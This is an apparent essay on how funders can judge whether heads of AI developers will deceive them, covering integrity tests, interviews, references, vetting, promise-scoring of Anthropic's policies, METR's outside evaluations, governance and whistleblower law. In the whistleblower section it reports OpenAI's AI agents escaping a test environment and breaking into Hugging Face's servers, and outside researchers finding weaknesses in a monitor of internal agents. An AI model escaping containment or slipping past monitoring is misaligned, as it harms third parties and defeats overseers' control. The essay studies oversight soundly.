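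Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, replied that the new analysis covered only part of the evidence and counted some questionnaires that weren't integrity tests. They also argued that the gap between publishers' results and others' doesn't prove bias. Other explanations are possible and even likely, they said; publishers might, for example, study better tests or have access to better data. A group of test publishers (Harris, Jones and colleagues, 2012) replied separately, emphasising that even the new analysis had found a meaningful relationship between test scores and misconduct.

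In *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency*, Van Iddekinge and colleagues responded that only about 30% of the 1993 studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the studies they excluded involved polygraphs and gave validities as high as .80, which they thought were probably inflated. They were right to be suspicious, because no other method in this field comes near .80.

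Sackett and colleagues recalculated the two analyses, got .44 and .18, and found no convincing reason for the difference. The .31 in the table is their average of the two, weighted by sample size. Ones and colleagues are right that a gap between publishers' results and other researchers' has several possible causes. But an outsider who can't inspect the publishers' data can't rule out the worst of them, so a funder should expect a validity nearer .18.

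Van Iddekinge and colleagues also estimated how well the tests predict misconduct itself, and the answer depended heavily on who reported it.

| Source of information about misconduct | Validity |
|---|---|
| All sources combined | .32 |
| The test-takers themselves | .42 |
| Other people | .11 |
| Employers' records | .15 |

The .42 is probably too high, because the same person takes the test and reports the later misconduct. Someone who admits to past theft on the test may also admit to later theft in a survey, while a practised liar may deny both. The figures based on records and other people's reports are probably too low, because they include only misconduct that somebody noticed. The true validity probably lies between the two, but a funder worries most about deception by people who would also deceive the test, and the .42 is weak evidence that the test would catch them.

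Even an integrity test that predicts misconduct only modestly well can help a large employer. Sackett explains that the case for these tests rests on whether a workforce chosen with them commits less misconduct overall. A supermarket chain hiring a thousand cashiers can tolerate many mistakes about individuals if it loses less money to theft in total. A funder backing one founder can't average out mistakes this way.

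### Combining the evidence by rule

A careful funder has to turn several pieces of evidence, such as interview scores, references and court records, into one decision. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of doing this. In the clinical method, people think the evidence over and perhaps discuss it. In mechanical combination, they apply a fixed rule, such as adding up the scores. Meehl had argued in a 1954 book that simple rules usually predict at least as well as experts.

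Later research has largely supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were substantially more accurate in 6% to 16%.

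*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared fixed rules with expert judgment in hiring and university admissions, using 25 samples from 17 studies. The rules' predictions correlated .44 with job performance and the experts' .28, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations well and often had more information about the candidates than the rules used. The rules' advantage was smaller for predicting promotion (.42 against .36), and under the strictest statistical adjustments it disappeared for two of the five outcomes.

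Experts do worse largely because they are inconsistent. They may give great weight to one candidate's career history and little to another's, usually without a good reason. The lens model, which Hartwig and Bond used to study lie detection, helps to show how much this can reduce accuracy. If the experts in the job-performance studies had no useful insight beyond what the rule captured, their accuracy would equal the rule's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between their predictions and the rule's. The rule's accuracy was .44 and the experts' was .28, so that correlation would have to be about .64.

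Inconsistency reduces experts' accuracy so much that a statistical model of an expert's own past judgments tends to predict better than the expert. The model gives each factor the average weight the expert gave it, right or wrong, and applies those weights the same way every time.

The most common objection is that a rule can't take account of unusual facts. In Meehl's example, a formula might predict very accurately whether someone will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg should ignore it. Similarly, a funder who finds that a founder forged a bank statement shouldn't average this with a charming interview. But people tend to see such exceptions too often, and Kuncel and colleagues report that experts' departures from a consistent rule usually add little or no accuracy. A funder can allow for real exceptions by listing in advance the few discoveries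 that would override the score.

Another objection is that we lack the data to calculate the right weights for judging heads of AI developers. Kuncel and colleagues answer that people can base the weights on earlier research or pooled expert opinion. Changing the weights usually changes predictions little, provided each item counts in the right direction. A funder could therefore score five kinds of evidence from 1 to 5, add the scores and still gain much of the benefit of consistency. But if the five measures barely relate to honesty, the prediction will be consistent but poor.

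### What a free interview adds

Many funders would accept all this and still want an ordinary conversation with the founder, because they think it can't do any harm. *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2012) tests that assumption.

In one study, 76 students each predicted another student's grades for one semester. They first interviewed the student for 20 minutes, asking whatever questions seemed useful, though some could ask only questions with two possible answers. They then received the student's previous grades and were told that these were the best single predictor. Most also predicted the grades of a second student they hadn't met.

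Participants' predictions of students' grades correlated at .61 with the actual grades when participants hadn't met the students, but at only .31 when they had interviewed them. Predictions based on previous grades alone would have correlated at .65. The interviews made the predictions worse through an error psychologists call dilution, in which participants gave less weight to previous grades, the only useful information.

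In some of the interviews, the student answering the questions secretly switched to random answers halfway through. The student said yes if the first letters of the last two words in the question came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. None of these interviews broke down, and participants who had received random answers were just as likely as the others to say that they had learned a lot about the person and that the interview had helped them. People are good at making a coherent story out of whatever they hear, and they become confident because the story is coherent.

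In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews, and half of the students saw ones with entirely random answers. When the researchers explained this and asked the students which kind they had seen, 19 of the 32 who had watched a random interview thought the answers were real. In a third experiment, people preferred a random interview to no interview.

Interviews didn't worsen predictions in the second experiment, where validity was .28 with an interview and .26 without one. Previous grades were also a much poorer guide for those students (.37), so there was less good information to dilute, which may explain the difference from the first experiment. If so, an unstructured conversation does the most harm to a funder who already has strong evidence, such as a long record of kept or broken promises. A funder without such evidence would lose less by talking to the founder, but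 might still come away with unjustified confidence.

The experiments used students and very few interviewees, and they measured grades rather than honesty. But a real case supports the same conclusion. In 1979, a change in the law forced a Texas medical school to admit 50 applicants it had initially rejected, largely because of their interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, they had done as well as the applicants the school had initially accepted.

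Funders will keep meeting founders because they need to negotiate terms and ask questions. They could still protect their judgment if, before the meeting, they scored the written evidence and decided how much the meeting could change the total score.

### References and confidential ratings

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary gave reference checks a validity of .26 for job performance, a figure that Sackett and colleagues did not re-estimate. This is lower than one might expect, because references come from people who have watched a candidate work for years, and such people judge character better than strangers do.

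The main reason is probably that referees hold back. The candidate usually chooses them, they gain nothing by being critical, and they may fear a lawsuit or the loss of a friend. When nearly every reference is glowing, readers can't use them to tell candidates apart. A reference can also reflect its writer more than the candidate. In 1981, Baxter and colleagues found that two letters by the same writer about different applicants were more alike than two letters by different writers about the same applicant.

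Confidentiality makes referees somewhat franker. Ceci and Peters reported in 1984 that people wrote less favourable letters when the applicant had given up the right to read them. Confidentiality may not be enough for a founder's former employees, who may hope to work with the same investors again. If they have signed agreements not to criticise the company, a funder can ask the developer to release them from those agreements in writing before the reference calls begin.

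The choice of referees matters at least as much. A funder can find former colleagues without the founder's help and end each call by asking who would disagree. Asking about events instead of character also helps. Few people will call a former boss dishonest, but many will answer "When did this person last give the board bad news, and how long did it take?" Asking every referee the same questions and scoring the answers on a fixed scale turns these calls into a structured assessment.

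When criticism is confidential, a rival or a dismissed employee can exaggerate without having to defend the story, and the founder can't answer an accusation they never hear. A funder should therefore give most weight to events that a document or a second witness can confirm, and tell the founder the substance of any serious allegation if doing so won't identify the source.

### How governments vet people in positions of trust

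Governments already carry out structured assessments of people who could do great damage. In the United States, anyone who needs access to classified information must hold a security clearance. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their jobs, debts, relatives, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant, including some whom the applicant didn't name. Government adjudicators then use their judgment, rather than a formula, to weigh the evidence under 13 published guidelines, which cover matters such as finances and personal conduct. They resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

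It is hard to know how well this works because the government never finds out what rejected applicants would have done with its secrets, an extreme case of range restriction. Betrayal is also so rare that even a useless procedure would clear mostly loyal people. The process has known failures, such as Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 and kept his clearance until his arrest in 1994. Researchers at the US Defense Department's personnel security centre, which sponsored *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* by Ones and colleagues, have found that most Americans caught spying had not planned to when they first received access. Even a perfect judgment of their character at that point might not have identified them. The government has since moved towards continuous vetting, in which automated checks look for new arrests, debts and other warning signs.

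Reliability programmes for nuclear workers focus more on watching people after they start work. Under Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules, anyone who wants to move around a US nuclear power plant without an escort must pass a psychological assessment and checks on their employment, credit and criminal history. The company that runs the plant decides whether to grant access. Afterwards, workers face random drug and alcohol tests, and supervisors and colleagues must report worrying behaviour.

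Serious sabotage by nuclear workers is rare, but it might be rare without these programmes too, since plants also have guards, alarms and rules against working alone in sensitive areas. The security scholars Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan reviewed past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). They warned organisations not to assume that background checks will solve the problem, or that colleagues will recognise and report warning signs.

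Bank regulation is the closest precedent for assessing the chief executives of AI developers. In the United Kingdom, a bank can't appoint a chief executive until regulators approve the candidate as "fit and proper". They consider honesty, integrity and reputation, as well as competence and financial soundness. The bank must collect references covering the past six years, in which former employers have to disclose certain kinds of misconduct. It must also reassess its senior managers every year. Regulators rarely issue formal refusals, partly because banks tend to withdraw doubtful candidates. As with clearances, there is therefore little evidence about whether regulators reject the right people.

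One British case shows what such a test can miss. Regulators approved Jes Staley as chief executive of Barclays in 2015, under an earlier version of these rules. In 2019, Barclays told the Financial Conduct Authority, in a letter Staley had approved, that he had not had a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator later obtained emails in which Staley described Epstein as one of his deepest friends. In 2023 it fined Staley and banned him from senior posts in finance for misleading it. He denied this and appealed, but a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. The decisive evidence came from old emails rather than an assessment of his character, but the regulator could act on it only because bank executives need its approval to keep their jobs.

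### The warning from the polygraph

Some US agencies also use the polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks a set series of questions. Examiners follow a standard procedure and often score the charts by numerical rules. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 review by the National Research Council, found that in a typical laboratory study the charts could be used to tell a random liar from a random truth teller about 86% of the time, far better than people do by watching and listening.

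In those studies, examiners mostly asked about a specific event, such as a staged theft. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done and has to ask vague questions about a whole career. According to the review, accuracy is probably lower in screening, and people can learn to beat the test. Ames passed two polygraph examinations while spying.

It is hard to find a few spies among thousands of loyal employees, even with a very accurate test. The review's example has 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test somewhat better than the typical one. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. With a higher threshold, just 39 innocent people would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

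The review concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for agencies to rely on when screening employees. It accepted that the prospect of a test might deter some people or prompt confessions, though these effects don't depend on the machine being accurate. Consistent scores are of little use if what they measure is only loosely related to honesty. A scoring sheet for founders could have the same flaw, and its total could make a funder more confident than a hunch would.

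### Assessing a founder who can refuse

Private funders are limited in how they can test integrity, because a sought-after founder who refuses a test can take money from someone else, whereas a bank executive who refuses a fitness test can't have the job. Most founders would probably turn down a psychological questionnaire or a polygraph, but a funder would lose little, since both are weak evidence about a well-coached individual.

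Other methods need less cooperation. A funder doesn't need the founder's permission to search court records, compare old promises with what happened, or call former colleagues. Structured interviews need the founder's consent, but founders expect to answer questions when they ask for money. A funder who asks every founder the same ten questions and scores the answers will seem well prepared rather than intrusive. Founders would also find it harder to refuse several funders who agreed on a common set of checks than to refuse one.

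If a founder refuses a reasonable request, the reason matters. Refusing a personality test is weak evidence of dishonesty, because plenty of honest people would find the test insulting. Refusing to release former employees from a ban on criticizing the company is more worrying, since an honest leader has less to lose from their criticism than a dishonest one. Even then, the founder may be following legal advice.

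*Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) examined 316 candidates to run companies backed by private investors. A consulting firm had interviewed each candidate for about four hours and rated them on roughly 30 characteristics. Candidates with greater general ability and stronger skills in getting things done went on to run more successful companies. This suggests that long, structured interviews can reveal something useful about senior leaders, but the study did not test whether they predict honesty.

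Nobody seems to have published a test of whether integrity questionnaires, structured interviews or scored references predict which chief executives will later deceive their investors or regulators. Such a study would need about 85 people to detect a validity of .30 with reasonable confidence, even if the outcome were measured on a continuous scale, and many more if only a few of them were ever caught in a serious deception. The leading AI developers have too few chief executives for a study of their own, so a funder would have to rely on evidence from other industries, where leaders face different temptations.

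## Checking the organisation rather than the person

Nobody can reliably identify the chief executives who will deceive their backers, but a company that deceives people usually leaves evidence, such as broken promises that can be dated, test results on file, and employees' knowledge of how decisions were made. A funder or government can look for this evidence, or insist on arrangements that make deception harder, and so depend less on its opinion of the leader. The main weakness of these checks is that most need some cooperation from the developer.

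### Scoring promises

A record of whether a developer has kept its promises needs the least cooperation from the developer, because a funder can build one from public documents. It shows how the developer behaves once a promise becomes inconvenient. It works badly when promises are vague or private, or when the developer has not yet had a reason to break them.

The scorer first copies the exact words of each promise, with the date and source, and writes down what would count as breaking it. Only then does the scorer look up what the developer did, and whether it announced any change before acting. A second person should score the same promises separately. The scale might look like this invented one:

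| Score | What the developer did |
|---|---|
| 3 | Kept the promise when keeping it was clearly costly |
| 2 | Announced a change well before the promise would have constrained it |
| 1 | Announced a change only when the promise was about to constrain it |
| 0 | Broke the promise without telling anyone beforehand |

Promises that cost nothing to keep get no score, since dishonest leaders keep those almost as often as honest ones.

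Anthropic is a good test of the method because people disagree strongly about its record. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen have said that conversations with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave them the impression that Anthropic's releases would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that the largest version beat its rivals on most common benchmarks.

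Anthropic never published a promise in those terms. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it said it had held back an early version of Claude in 2022 and generally kept capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up progress. But it argued in the same document that safety researchers need access to the most capable models.

The company's written safety rules are easier to check. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. It allowed itself to revise the policy with the board's approval, as long as it noted changes before they took effect. In February 2026 it replaced the promise to pause with a narrower one. *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.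 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued.

| Assurance | Later conduct | Notice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases would not push the frontier forward (early private talks, as two people remember them) | Released Claude 3 in March 2024 | None in public | None, because there is no agreed wording |
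| Pause if safety measures fall behind (September 2023) | Narrowed the promise in February 2026 | Announced with the new policy | 1 or 2 |
| Protect dangerous models against theft, including by some insiders (policy before May 2025) | Narrowed which insiders the protection had to cover | About a week before Anthropic first applied the standard | 1 |

The second score depends on how close Anthropic was to having to pause, which outsiders can't easily tell. Two careful scorers could disagree about it, and reporting the average of their answers, 1.5, would hide that uncertainty.

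Defenders of Anthropic say that changing one's mind isn't deceit. Heads of AI companies make plans under great uncertainty, and someone who abandons a plan because rivals moved faster than expected may have been sincere at the start. This is a good answer to an accusation of lying, but a weaker one to a funder who relied on the promise to pause, because people seek promises partly to protect themselves if the other side later changes its mind. If Anthropic would pause only when it still thought pausing was wise, the funder was relying on Anthropic's future judgment.

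The direction of the changes is also evidence of whether a company is sincere. A company that sincerely rethinks its rules should sometimes make them stricter, even when this costs money. If nearly every revision loosens a rule that was about to constrain the company, sincere rethinking is a less likely explanation. Anthropic's revisions went both ways. The 2026 policy weakened the promise to pause but added regular public risk reports and some outside review of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy, including a new threshold for the automation of AI research.

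Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sensibly argues that some loosening of a rule is acceptable when the evidence supports it, because a company that could never loosen its rules would have to avoid strict ones in the first place. But Mowshowitz thinks the bar for loosening a rule should be much higher when the rule is about to matter, and that a company should sometimes accept real disadvantages from keeping a rule it has come to think is dumb. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions so far about which models to release.

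A verdict like "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison. A funder choosing between developers should score each on the same kinds of promise and record which promises each declined to make. Otherwise a company that never promised to pause will look better than one that promised and later backed out.

### Letting outsiders look inside

In an outside evaluation, people the developer doesn't control examine its systems, records or claims. This can settle questions that public documents can't, such as how close a company is to one of its own thresholds. But evaluators depend on the developer to open its files and let its staff talk, so they usually see only what it agrees to show.

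METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most ambitious example so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next one, a company's models could improve faster than anyone can check them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the models for the project. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

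METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, though other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

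Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

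The reason is plausible, because a description of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a rival. Some people who worry about an AI race would also want it kept from competitors. But a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason, so a funder can't learn much from it. METR did secure useful protections, since it could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say which conclusions depended on that material. It still thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

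METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached 2. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

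This mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the stronger view of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that the threshold "has already been crossed". On November 10, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

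Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, on a point where reassurance suited the company. But nothing here shows that it lied. The public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, and METR learned about the private doubts because Anthropic gave it the private report. Even a perceptive visitor would not have uncovered the difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" by meeting the chief executive.

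The assessment also shows several ways outside evaluation can fail. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, which gives evaluators that depend on such access a reason to soften their criticism.

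So far METR has published criticism anyway. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. The terms of access seem to matter too. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Four developers took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that they had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Heavy redaction therefore isn't inevitable, though it may be harder to avoid when the subject is how to do AI research faster.

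### Audits and ratings

Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices, and that the company can still require some redactions. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have also pledged to the White House that they will use outside auditors or evaluators.

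In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues propose a fuller plan with four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of the developer's information on trust. At the highest, they monitor the developer continuously and could detect deliberate deception. The levels are useful to a funder because "audited" can refer to any of them, and only the upper ones offer much protection against a dishonest leader.

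In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is much to audit yet. An accountant can check a company's stated profit because people agree on what profit is. But there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra wants outside evaluators to investigate as scientists do and publish as much evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators to be honest, but not to have judged difficult questions correctly. Publishing the evidence would also expose evaluators who were incompetent or too friendly to the companies they were evaluating.

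The best reason to object to redactions is that a funder who trusts a developer because METR does, but can't see METR's evidence, has replaced a judgment about the developer's people with one about METR's. That is still an improvement if the evaluators have less to gain from a favourable answer. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need developers' fees, though it needs their cooperation.

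Comparative ratings are a less demanding way to check developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, has a panel of experts grade developers on matters such as risk assessment, safety policies and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and five other developers received grades in the D range. No developer scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI systems more capable than people.

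Such grades can embarrass a company into publishing a missing policy, and they give a busy partner a starting point. But the panel works mainly from public documents and companies' survey answers, so a developer can raise its grade by writing better documents. Ranking developers, like comparing two people's honesty, also doesn't establish whether the best one is good enough, and this panel evidently thinks the top developer isn't safe enough.

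### Who can remove whom

Unlike evaluators, who can describe a problem, directors can dismiss the person responsible for it. Governance arrangements are supposed to prevent a leader from acting alone. For that to work, directors need the legal power to intervene and enough information to know when to use it.

Anthropic is unusual in having a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, with the number rising over time to a majority. The board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees can only change who sits on the board, so they can't give the chief executive orders or block a release themselves.

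A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, but it also means that a nearly united group of investors could remove the check. Anthropic's 2023 description of the trust didn't give the voting thresholds. A company that lists its shares has to file its charter publicly, so a funder can now look up the exact votes required instead of asking whether the trust is "independent".

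Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business, OpenAI Group, and can remove them. Those directors can dismiss the chief executive. The foundation held about 26% of the shares at the time of the reorganisation, so its control comes from special voting rights rather than ownership. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to hold back a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained a commitment that directors would put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

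On paper, this gives the nonprofit more direct control than Anthropic's trust has. But when the new structure took effect, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, including the chief executive, Sam Altman. A foundation director who wanted to overrule the company's board would mostly be overruling fellow foundation directors.

Legal powers can also prove too weak in practice. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Part-time directors and trustees depend on management for most of what they know. An organisation chart therefore shows a funder only the upper limit on how well a leader can be controlled. To find out how much control exists in practice, the funder could ask whether directors have their own staff, whether evaluators report directly to them, and when the directors last refused the chief executive something important.

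### Making false statements costly

A leader who might lie to a funder in private has more reason to be careful in a legal document. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and US securities law now covers much of what it tells investors. If the registration statement, the document a company files before such a sale, contained an important falsehood, investors who bought those shares can sue without proving the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the executives who signed it are also liable, unless they can show they investigated with reasonable care. For later statements, investors generally have to prove the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless about it.

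Anthropic's announcement that it had met its acceleration threshold appeared in one of these filings, so the company had a strong incentive to word it accurately. But companies also respond to liability by being vague. Courts rarely punish general optimism, and a sincere opinion is usually safe unless it misleads by omitting facts. Cotra's complaint about safety claims too imprecise to disprove applies here too, because a judge probably can't test a claim that an auditor can't.

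Securities law also compensates only investors who lose money because of a lie, so someone who might be harmed by an unsafe model but owns no shares has no claim under it. A false statement about safety may not matter legally if it wouldn't have influenced investors. Delaware law helps slightly, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders with $2 million of stock in a listed company of this kind can sue to enforce that duty.

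California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for companies that spend billions of dollars on computing power. Damage to a developer's reputation might be a stronger deterrent, but only if the violation were discovered.

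### Staff who can speak

People usually discover lies through documents, confessions or what others tell them, and employees can supply all three. They know which tests failed and who decided to ignore the results. They also have salaries, shares and careers to lose, so this check depends on whether they can speak up safely.

The California law protects employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Anthropic's staff gained further protection when the company listed, because federal law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover reports of AI dangers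 more generally. These protections are limited, because many alarming decisions break no law and the California law doesn't cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

That gap became important in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it fired them for a breach of trust, not for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

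The researchers deny this. Korbak had been dealing with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in July. OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

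Both accounts fit what is publicly known. A company protecting secrets would cite confidentiality and give few details about its former staff, and so would a company punishing people for being too frank with an evaluator. To tell the two apart, someone would need to see the policy, what the researchers shared, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar things. The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). An independent member of one of those bodies could read the investigation file and publish a finding without revealing the file's secrets.

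OpenAI has allowed some outside scrutiny. Two weeks after the dispute became public, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which two outside researchers found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, though METR had not verified this.

The researchers also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This could be true even if OpenAI was right about the misconduct, because the remaining staff may not know what they are allowed to share. The effect on oversight could be large. If five employees know about a concealed test result and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 83%. If fear reduces each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report falls to 41%. A funder could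 reduce the staff's uncertainty by asking for a written agreement, before an evaluation starts, about which staff may talk to the evaluators and what they may share.

### What remains for character

Supporters of judging character can accept all these checks and still argue that a leader's integrity is indispensable, because no set of rules covers everything. Economists have developed this point in detail. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) starts from the fact that people can't write a contract for every eventuality, so whoever controls an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open. For an AI developer, that could include what to do about an unexpected kind of test result, or how much to tell outsiders after an accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a rule might have required a report, but someone still had to decide how candid to be.

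The argument is strong, but it supports a narrower conclusion than its supporters often want. Even when rules can't settle an unforeseen case, they can specify who decides it. A developer can require two people to approve an exception, or have a system stop by default until directors have met. These checks still depend on good character, but not on everyone involved having it. One person's objection may bring a concealed danger to light, whereas under a single unchecked leader, disclosure depends entirely on that leader.

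A more serious difficulty is that checks themselves depend on candour. To illustrate how much this matters with invented numbers, suppose a developer faces 100 decisions in which it would benefit from concealing something. A leader with integrity would conceal something in 5 of them, and a leader without integrity in 50. With no checks, choosing the better leader would prevent 45 concealments. If checks stopped 80% of concealments whoever was in charge, one would get through under the better leader and 10 under the worse, so character would make a difference of only 9.

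But a dishonest leader would probably also mislead the evaluators, choose compliant directors and frighten the staff. If the checks then stop only 40% of that leader's concealments, 30 get through, and the difference is 29. Strong checks make a leader's character much less important only if they keep working when the leader wants them to fail. Court records, inspectors with a right of entry and legal protection for staff come closest to meeting that condition. An evaluation in which the developer can refuse requests and redact the findings is further from meeting it.

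Leaders also help to decide which checks exist, at least until the law requires them. A funder can therefore learn about a leader's character without relying on charm, by looking at what the leader did when a check was optional, such as whether the company let evaluators publish criticism or gave up its veto. A dishonest leader can accept one inspection for show, but it is harder to keep doing so for years when the inspections keep finding embarrassing things.

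## How far a good impression should change a decision

Checks on a developer don't cover every risk, so a funder has to decide whether to accept the risks that remain. Suppose the funder thinks there is an 80% chance that the chief executive is honest, and then the two have a long dinner that goes very well. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives how much the dinner should change that estimate. Another short calculation gives the probability of honesty the funder needs before going ahead.

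### What one meeting is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. An 80% chance of honesty is 80 to 20, or odds of 4. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one, so odds of 4 become 4/5.

In the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies. The likelihood ratio for "seemed honest" is therefore 61/53, or about 1.15. If the chance that someone is honest starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, a good impression raises the odds to 4.6 to 1, or 82%. Judges disbelieved 39% of truths and 47% of lies, so "seemed to be lying" divides the odds by 47/39, or about 1.2. That lowers them from 4 to 1 to 3.3 to 1, or 77%.

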